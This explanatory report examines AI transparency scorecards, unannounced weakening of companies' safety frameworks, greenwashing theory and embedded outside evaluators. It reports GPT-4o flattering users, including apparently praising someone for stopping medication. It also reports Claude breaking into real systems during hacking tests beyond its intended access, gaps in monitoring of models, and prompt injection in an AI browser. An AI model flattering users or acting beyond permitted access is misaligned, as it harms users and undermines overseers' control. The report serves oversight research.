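Readers who don't have time to read several hundred pages may turn to a scorecard. Four recent ones cover quite different things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they reveal about building their models and what happens after release. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI models to judge how fully developers documented a weighted list of subjects. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies' safety practices.

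| Scorecard | What it covers | Scores | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 100 yes-or-no indicators | Average 41; IBM 95; xAI and Midjourney 14 | Training data, computing power, how people use the models and with what effects |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents, 45 entries each | No overall score | 135 of 240 safety entries empty; only four agents with their own system card |
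| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models, score out of 100% | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%; most developers below 60% | Deception, hallucination, child safety |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, top grade worth 4.3 | Anthropic 2.66; OpenAI 2.28; Google DeepMind 2.01; Mistral 0.33 | Plans for controlling very advanced AI; independent review of safety tests |

xAI shows how much the choice of subjects matters. It is among the leaders in the Atlas, joint last in the transparency index and seventh of nine in the safety index, with an F. The scorecards cover different models and dates, which explains part of the disagreement. But xAI's card for Grok 4.1 also concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks, and only 15% to training data. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their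 100 indicators to data, computing power and other ingredients.

Some of the Atlas's subjects come from companies, because Mamirov and colleagues built their list from headings in existing documents, along with European rules and an earlier transparency index. They then weighted each subject, giving five points each to weapons and cyberattack, four each to deception, hallucination and child safety, and two to flattery of users.

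These weights help determine which gaps look largest. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety. Flattery could not have made this list, because developers would have lost only 100 points even if they had written nothing about it for any of the 50 models. The ranking therefore reflects both what the industry neglects and what the researchers think matters.

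Companies earn a point on the transparency index for disclosing which risks they considered, and nine of the 13 did, but a short, convenient list can earn the same point as a broad one. Wan and colleagues warn that companies' lists may be narrower than those of researchers, policymakers or civil society. They also see a benefit in publishing the lists, because outsiders can then run tests that match them. Only four companies reported risk results when they released their models, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

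The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop is a poor measure of how much openness declined, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Seven companies prepared their own reports, half as many as the year before. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared, such as AI21 Labs with its energy use.

Staufer and colleagues found that developers usually test the underlying model, while customers use an agent, which adds tools, memory and permission to act. A list of dangers would not reveal this gap, and a model card can include every expected section without describing the agent being sold. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of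 autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

One of the Future of Life Institute's graders objected to the categories, complaining of "no discussion of how risks are chosen". Yet the institute's own indicator for dangerous capabilities gives priority to weapons, hacking, self-improvement and deception or misaligned goals, and its evidence comes from the companies' cards. The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. This year it added indicators for major incidents and military use, for which it could draw on news reports and other outside evidence. Scorecard compilers can assess risks outside the companies' list, but only if they have another source of facts.

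### What outsiders study without being asked

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found considerable outside research on several subjects that companies neglect, which suggests that companies' categories don't control what outsiders study. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly.

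Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Outsiders were particularly thorough on bias, offensive content and differences in performance between groups. Developers' reporting on bias and the environment had declined. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely in its most recent release.

The comparison somewhat favors outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found most outside studies by searching for these subjects, so those studies were bound to cover at least one of them, while developers' reports were included even if they covered none. The team also left out evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, which deal with other dangers. The study therefore can't show how outsiders divide their time between bias and biological weapons, but it does show that a substantial body of research on bias exists without much help from the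 companies' own reports.

Outsiders did much worse on labour conditions, which they rarely evaluated. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the subject. A researcher can test a chatbot for bias by asking it thousands of questions, but can't find out that way what a contractor in another country paid someone to read violent messages all day. Environmental impact is similarly hard to assess, since a researcher may need to know where a data centre is, and some operators won't disclose even that.

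Leaving a subject out of a system card narrows scrutiny more when outsiders need the company's records than when they can buy the product and test it. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, but security researchers discovered in 2025 that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Comet was easy to obtain, and finding a vulnerability in it would impress their peers.

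### The flattery that users noticed first

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which the model effusively praised terrible ideas, and one in which it appeared to congratulate someone for stopping medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The August 2024 system card for GPT-4o covered the usual dangers and discussed users becoming emotionally attached to the model, but it included no test for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The problem was already well known. Anthropic's researchers had been publishing on it since 2022, and OpenAI's own rules for its models' behaviour included not being sycophantic. In February 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford reported that GPT-4o and two rivals changed their answers in 58% of cases when a user objected.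 Many of these changes were improvements, but in about 15% of cases the model abandoned a correct answer.

OpenAI explained in early May how it had missed the change. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests that governed the release measured flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People tend to like praise, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was poorly suited to catching flattery.

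Flattery then quickly appeared in the documents. In the GPT-5 card that August, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a flattery score of 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements from real conversations, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests. The flattery figures are OpenAI's own, and GPT-4o is an easy model to beat, even in a corrected version, because OpenAI had just withdrawn it for flattery. But outsiders now have a flattery score to challenge, which the GPT-4o card did not give them.

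Users had changed the company's agenda in a few days, without special access or a scorecard. It helped that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, the change was sudden, and anyone could recognise it from a screenshot. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might have caused as much harm and drawn much less attention. Users would also struggle to spot a fault as rare as the backup deletions by Calder's imaginary office assistant. Each affected customer would probably assume that a colleague had deleted the files.

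The episode also gives reason to doubt the usual ranking of dangers. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers named psychosis and suicide, along with cybersecurity, among the largest risks that have already materialised, and linked such harms partly to sycophancy. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths, and those claims are for courts to settle. But the Atlas gives this subject only two points out of a hundred, and it may already have contributed to more deaths than some subjects given five.

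### Comparison or crowding out

The best argument for shared categories is that documents are hard to compare without them. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 section titles in the model documents they studied, most of them from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. A buyer comparing ten such documents would spend most of the time looking for the right paragraph.

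A shared list also makes omissions easier to notice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could criticise xAI for publishing no results on AI research because they expected to find some. A similar complaint that the GPT-4o card left out flattery would have had little force in 2024, because there was no comparable expectation that companies would report on it.

Companies often use the same heading for tests that have little in common. For cyberattacks, Google uses a set of challenges that it built with a partner, while OpenAI uses its own simulated networks. Anthropic uses CyberGym, a public test with 1,507 tasks, to help judge how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 is, though its framework has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The Chinese company Z.ai reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, but presents the score as an achievement and draws no conclusion about risk. Readers can tell which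 companies have a chapter on hacking much more easily than they can compare the models' ability to hack.

These categories may plausibly draw attention away from other harms, but this is hard to prove. Reporting on bias and the environment shrank while chapters on catastrophic risk grew, but the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for the decline. One said that, in "the current political climate", the company played down bias. Another said that companies avoid environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of good methods or staff. If they are right, cutting the chapters on catastrophic risk would not restore reporting on bias and the environment.

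Testing one subject is more likely to crowd out testing others when they all depend on the same scarce resource, such as early access to a model or a company's budget for outside testers. If a testing team spends a week on hacking before a release, it has less time for mental health. That may be the right choice, but the company usually makes it, and readers seldom learn which subjects it turned down.

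A common list of risks works better as a minimum than as a complete account. The European code takes roughly this approach, requiring every signatory to assess four risks and look for others. The second requirement is much easier to satisfy with a token effort. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business results "or if regulation forces us". If that is right, a company that has assessed the four required risks has little reason to look for a fifth before its users encounter one.

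## How safety frameworks are revised without readers noticing

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, and anyone who checks the company against only the current text will miss what changed. Suppose Calder, the imaginary maker of an office assistant, promises in its first framework to count wrongly deleted files before every release and to hold back any assistant that deletes them in more than one job in a thousand. The second version says only that Calder "may" run the count before "major" releases. If Calder then releases an assistant that wipes a shared backup once in 200 jobs, it breaks the promise in the first version, but an auditor who has only the second will find that it complied.

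Outsiders do catch some of these edits. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained about OpenAI's missing risk assessments, runs AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and two of the companies revised theirs during the study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal practices. They argue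 that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

### Counting the changes nobody announced

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how safety frameworks change between versions. It covers the twelve developers that published frameworks following the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Only seven of them had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and tracked 710 commitments, including those that first appeared in the newer version of a pair.

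A commitment is any statement that the company will do something, however weakly it puts it. A change counts as material if it alters at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how firmly the company binds itself, for example "will" or "may"
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Rewording a safety framework doesn't change a company's commitments if the new wording is equally strong. Removing an item from a list that begins with "including" does change them, because the company had promised to cover everything on the list.

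For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, without comparing the two texts. There were three possible answers:

| Change to the framework | What the company announced | Zhu's category |
|---|---|---|
| Meta had promised not to release a "high" risk model, and now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough | It had changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
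| Microsoft will discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six | It was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and now keeps only an optional clause on outside evaluation | Nothing, in a changelog of twelve items | Silent |

Microsoft's readers could tell that the timetable had changed but not that the discussions would be half as frequent. Whether that counts as disclosure is a matter of judgement, so Zhu calculated the silent revision rate in two ways. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then

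strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence and the lenient rate doesn't.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is therefore 31%, or 67% if partially announced changes are also counted as unannounced.

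GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment, which was the most important change, and Anthropic explained why at length. But its published account of the revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, did not mention that Anthropic had stopped promising to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits, in a looser form, to a different document.

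### Most changes were hard to find

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision:

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
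| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

These rates depend partly on how finely a researcher divides the text. A company might announce that it has revised its testing rules without saying whether they are now stricter or looser. If a researcher splits those rules into three commitments, that one sentence can count as three partial announcements. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even at the lenient rate, readers would have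 missed all the changes in a fifth of the sections.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research in a way that readers could easily miss. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed the wording to "has been used" and "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This removed the example figure of 2x and the specific years for comparison. It also removed "can", so a model that could speed up research now falls short of the threshold until someone has used it that way. Google DeepMind kept the new wording in version 3.1.

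Flynn, King and Dragan announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), where they wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of the company's critical capability levels. They did not mention the missing number. Zhu classed this as a partial announcement. The framework's own section on past changes listed only the dates of earlier versions. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), published the same day, opened with the new material on manipulation and on models that resist shutdown, which were also the first two items in Google's announcement.

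### Redlines, lists, stories and nothing

Companies account for their revisions in three ways, if they do so at all. A redline marks every insertion and deletion in a copy of the document, an itemised account lists individual changes, and a narrative account describes the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. Zhu found no account of any kind for xAI's four revisions. In the most recent, in June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test called MASK and replaced it with a general standard of acceptable risk.

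Itemised accounts did slightly better than narrative ones, with a strict rate of 61% compared with 70%, but with only eight pairs the difference could easily be chance. Length didn't help much either. The strict rate tended to be lower when the company listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to establish that firmly.

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in a blog post and version 3.1 mainly in a short list inside the document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only version without a press release, though Google added two paragraphs to the version 3.0 post. Despite the quieter launch, 48% of the changes in version 3.1 went unannounced by a strict count, compared with 75% in version 3.0.

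A redline shows every edit, so its silent revision rate is zero by definition. Zhu tested how much this helps in practice, using Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its safety framework. The redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history adequately described only three. Readers of the redline still had to work out which edits mattered, and for two of the five changes Anthropic never stated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

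Anthropic lists redlines beside several versions of its policy but not beside version 3.0, its largest revision. In that version, Anthropic reorganised the policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap and regular risk reports. It may have omitted a redline simply because most of the text would have been marked as changed. Readers of version 3.0 needed a list of the old commitments with a note on what had happened to each.

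### Were the changes mostly for the worse?

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so we can't conclude from it that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the new commitments count as improvements, the share of changes for the worse drops to about 48%, but nobody has a good way to judge whether a new commitment on manipulation makes up for a lost one on outside testing. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

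More worryingly, companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs, though sometimes only slightly.

This result is less solid than it looks. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies omitted the two kinds of change about equally often, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its two revisions but none of the 23 weakenings. Without those revisions, the rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

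### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first classified the changes using rules Zhu had written. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Versions of Claude also did later rounds, which turned up more disagreements, and Zhu settled them. No other person classified the changes independently, so the final decisions were Zhu's, and Zhu had designed the measure and had a hypothesis about the answer.

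It is also awkward that an Anthropic model helped grade Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, close to the average.

The hardest decision was whether a company had announced a change or only partially announced it. Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty, and on this question their agreement with Zhu was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. A re-examination during the study lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. So "nearly two-thirds" is a reasonable summary of the strict result, but a human coder needs to confirm the 30%.

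Banks and drug companies also revise their policies, but nobody has measured how many of their changes go unannounced, so we can't tell whether 64 per cent is unusually high or ordinary.

### What investors miss in annual reports

The closest accounting study, *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), tested whether readers notice when familiar wording changes. It compared American companies' quarterly and annual reports with their earlier ones, then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had barely changed their reports and betting against those that had changed them a lot. The best version of this strategy earned 1.88% a month more than its risk would explain, or over 22% a year.

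The changes also helped predict later profits and even bankruptcies. Yet share prices did not react when the reports came out. Investors apparently didn't compare the new reports with the old ones, so prices adjusted only when the news arrived in some other form.

Cohen described one such case to Harvard Magazine (2019). Apple warned about the American trade war with China in its 2018 annual report, but its shares plunged only three or four weeks later, when the company said the same thing publicly. Cohen said a careful reader of the report could have made about 10% by betting against the shares. One case chosen in hindsight proves little, since many warnings in annual reports come to nothing, but it illustrates the pattern in the larger sample.

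The researchers think investors overlook changes partly because most annual reports don't describe how they differ from the previous year's. When a report did include such comparisons, investors were more likely to respond appropriately. This suggests that readers will use a comparison if they get one, which is encouraging for changelogs.

Cohen and colleagues could use later profits and share prices to show that the overlooked changes mattered. Zhu has no equivalent measure, and seven companies are too few to show whether weaker commitments lead to more accidents. Zhu also measured what companies announced and did not test what readers noticed. Still, if investors with money at stake overlook changes in documents they read for a living, policy researchers and reporters probably overlook some too. Researchers and reporters do have the advantage of only a dozen frameworks to watch. Software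 can compare two versions in seconds, but someone has to run it and read the result.

### Carelessness or tactics

Changelogs may fail to mention dropped promises without any intent to mislead, because the people who write them record what they meant to do. A team might decide to make its safeguards less prescriptive, rewrite a chapter, and list "less prescriptive safeguards" as the change, without anyone counting the promises the rewrite removed. Zhu connects this with Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which described how specialisation can prevent any part of an organisation from seeing all of the organisation's departures from the rules.

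The best evidence for this view is that companies also underreported good news. In revisions that came with an account of the changes, they did not fully announce 94 of the 151 new commitments. A company managing its image carefully would have claimed credit for those. Meta and Anthropic also announced the changes most likely to bring criticism, although a change to a commitment as famous as Anthropic's pause would have been hard to hide.

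Zhu thinks carelessness can't explain why weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings, and finds a better explanation in work by John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson on organisations whose public structure differs from what they do. Such an organisation would naturally talk more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't claim anyone intended this, and suggests the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new material.

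Carelessness could also explain why changelogs omit more weakenings than strengthenings. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed four kinds of information that it would use to monitor models after release. In version 3.0 it wrote only "post-market monitoring". Someone trying to shorten the document could have made that cut without thinking of it as a weakening. Strengthening a commitment usually takes a deliberate decision, which people remember when they write the changelog. Much of the gap comes from one company, so the evidence for a general strategy is weak.

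The word "sharpened" is harder to explain as forgetfulness, because Flynn and colleagues evidently knew that the definitions had changed. It resembles the flattering word choice that researchers find in annual reports. They may also have meant it sincerely, since they wrote that they aimed to single out the most critical threats, and a narrower definition is sharper in that sense. Either way, a reader would expect a sharper threshold to be more precise, but the revision removed the only number in this one.

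An outsider who suspects a problem can compare versions only if the old one still exists. Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, with a changelog covering four versions. When Zhu looked for the first three, Anthropic had withdrawn them, so nobody could check the changelog against them. A text can also change without getting a new version number. In March 2025, Meta's framework was still labelled 1.1, but Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of its scope, so the framework now applied only to models that exceeded the most capable ones available, and no longer to models that equalled them. Zhu found both copies in the Internet Archive.

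## What outside checking adds to a company's own account

Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework, as long as both are public. Most other claims in a risk document rest on evidence only the company has. To check them, outsiders must find evidence elsewhere or persuade the company to share its own. The threat of a check may also change what the company publishes, though not always for the better.

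### How punishing half-truths can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, study companies that publish good environmental news and withhold the bad, which gives them a better image than they deserve. The cruise company Royal Caribbean, for instance, advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed the system on only three of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. American electricity companies did something similar under a voluntary federal programme that let them report on single projects instead of the whole business. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported cuts in greenhouse gases while their total emissions rose, whereas companies outside the programme reduced theirs.

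In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, and each turns out to be a success or a failure. The manager may or may not learn each result early. He can publish what he knows or withhold it, but he can't lie. If he publishes a success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. If she can prove that he was hiding a failure, she starts a campaign that costs the company money. She doesn't punish companies that admit failure or say nothing.

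Let u be the value of a success, d the value of a failure, α the chance that the activist catches a half-truth, and P the cost of her campaign. The most a company can gain from a half-truth is u − d, so the strength of the deterrent is

η = αP / (u − d).

When η is zero, every manager who knows of one success and one failure publishes only the success. When η is 1 or more, none of them does. Some publish both results, and others publish nothing.

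To see who does which, suppose that a success is worth 100 points and a failure nothing, and that managers have an even chance of learning each result. One company's activities succeed 80% of the time, and another's succeed 20% of the time. Each manager knows of one success and one failure. Investors know these odds and correctly anticipate how each company behaves. The company is then worth:

| What the manager publishes | Good record, no penalty | Good record, expected penalty of 60 | Poor record, no penalty | Poor record, expected penalty of 60 |
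|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the success | 167 | 120 | 111 | 60 |
| Nothing | 133 | 127 | 22 | 22 |

With no penalty, both companies publish only the success. An expected penalty of 60 points, such as a 30% chance of losing 200, makes the company with the poor record publish everything. Investors expected two failures from it, so reporting one success helps it and staying silent would hurt it badly. The company with the good record stops publishing. Investors already expected it to succeed and think it may not have its results yet, so it loses little by staying silent. The activist has stopped the companies from publishing only the success, but the public now knows less than before.

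Lyon and Maxwell expect this response, which they call "clamming up", mainly from companies that usually do well but know little about their own effects. An AI developer with a good reputation and patchy testing would fit this description. Harsher punishment doesn't help, since the company with the good record still says nothing when the expected penalty is 100. But if its manager had a 90% chance of learning each result, silence would be worth only 57 points, and he would publish both results.

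The activist in the model also can't rely on later events, which reveal how many failures there were but not which ones the manager knew about when he published. Someone has to look at the company's records at the time. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside AI companies, because an accident a year later wouldn't show whether the developer had seen a warning.

Staying silent may be riskier for a company than it is in the model. British lawmakers criticised Google for its late model card, and the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's missing risk assessments. But both companies had promised these documents, so outsiders knew to look for them. Outsiders are unlikely to complain about missing results from a test they have never heard of.

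### Scrutiny in 46 countries

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) studied whether scrutiny affects companies' environmental disclosures. Their summary in Work in Progress, *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), describes data from 2005 to 2008 on thousands of companies headquartered in 46 countries. They wanted to know which companies published many unimportant indicators and left out the important ones. *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, an earlier version of the research by Marquis and Toffel (2012), describes the result of this selective disclosure as "an impression of transparency".

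If a manufacturer publishes eight of ten environmental indicators, and the two missing ones account for 90% of the damage it does, it has disclosed 80% of the indicators but only 10% of the harm. Marquis and colleagues found that companies were less likely to disclose selectively when they faced scrutiny from civil society and when global norms of transparency had spread to their country. The most damaging companies were also less selective, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny.

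This is encouraging, but less selective disclosure could mean fuller reports or, in principle, fewer of them. A company that publishes nothing discloses none of its indicators and none of its harm, so there is no gap between the two. Countries with active campaign groups may also differ in other ways, such as having stricter laws.

Repeating the study for AI would be difficult, because researchers have no agreed measure of risk that would tell them which omissions matter most.

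### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has read more of Anthropic's unpublished evidence than most outsiders. For a March 2026 review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research. Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe very low, partly because of an internal survey on how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind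 of research.

The October review allows a more direct comparison between a public document and a fuller one. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report, while the public got a redacted one. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they used only that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

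The reviewed section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight linked claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

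METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is more important than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the reassurance may not last beyond the next model or two. There would be more reason to expect the safeguards to keep working if METR had trusted them.

The unpublished material also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report describes this monitoring in a long appendix, including automated review of what models have done inside the company and tests of how well that review works, but it omits the examples that changed METR's view. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, because a detailed account of a gap in monitoring could help somebody exploit it. Simula's researchers, working from Anthropic's public card for Fable 5, could point out flattering wording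 but had no way to discover a gap like this.

In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using the private report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is serious because a safety framework depends on the company noticing when a model reaches a threshold.

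Outsiders can also improve a company's account before they have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for METR.

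### Who controls the evaluators

Evaluators can learn more inside a company, but the company can set conditions on what they see and publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top, so readers at least knew that OpenAI had approved any criticism in it.

Both companies offered better terms in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access", and compared such evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to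 publish.

In September, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company.

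The terms differ considerably between METR's arrangement at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. Details of the OpenAI arrangements come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
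|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can keep out | Confidential details, through narrow redactions | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Confidential information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
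| What the evaluator can reveal about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refusals affected its findings | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its findings |

OpenAI controls the scope of some outside assessments more than others. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has the narrower job of judging how well OpenAI's existing alignment tests detect problems such as deception, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

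The restriction on internal models could matter most. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but can publish results only about released ones. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, but they can't test internal ones at all, so internal models are where the public most needs an insider's findings. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings.

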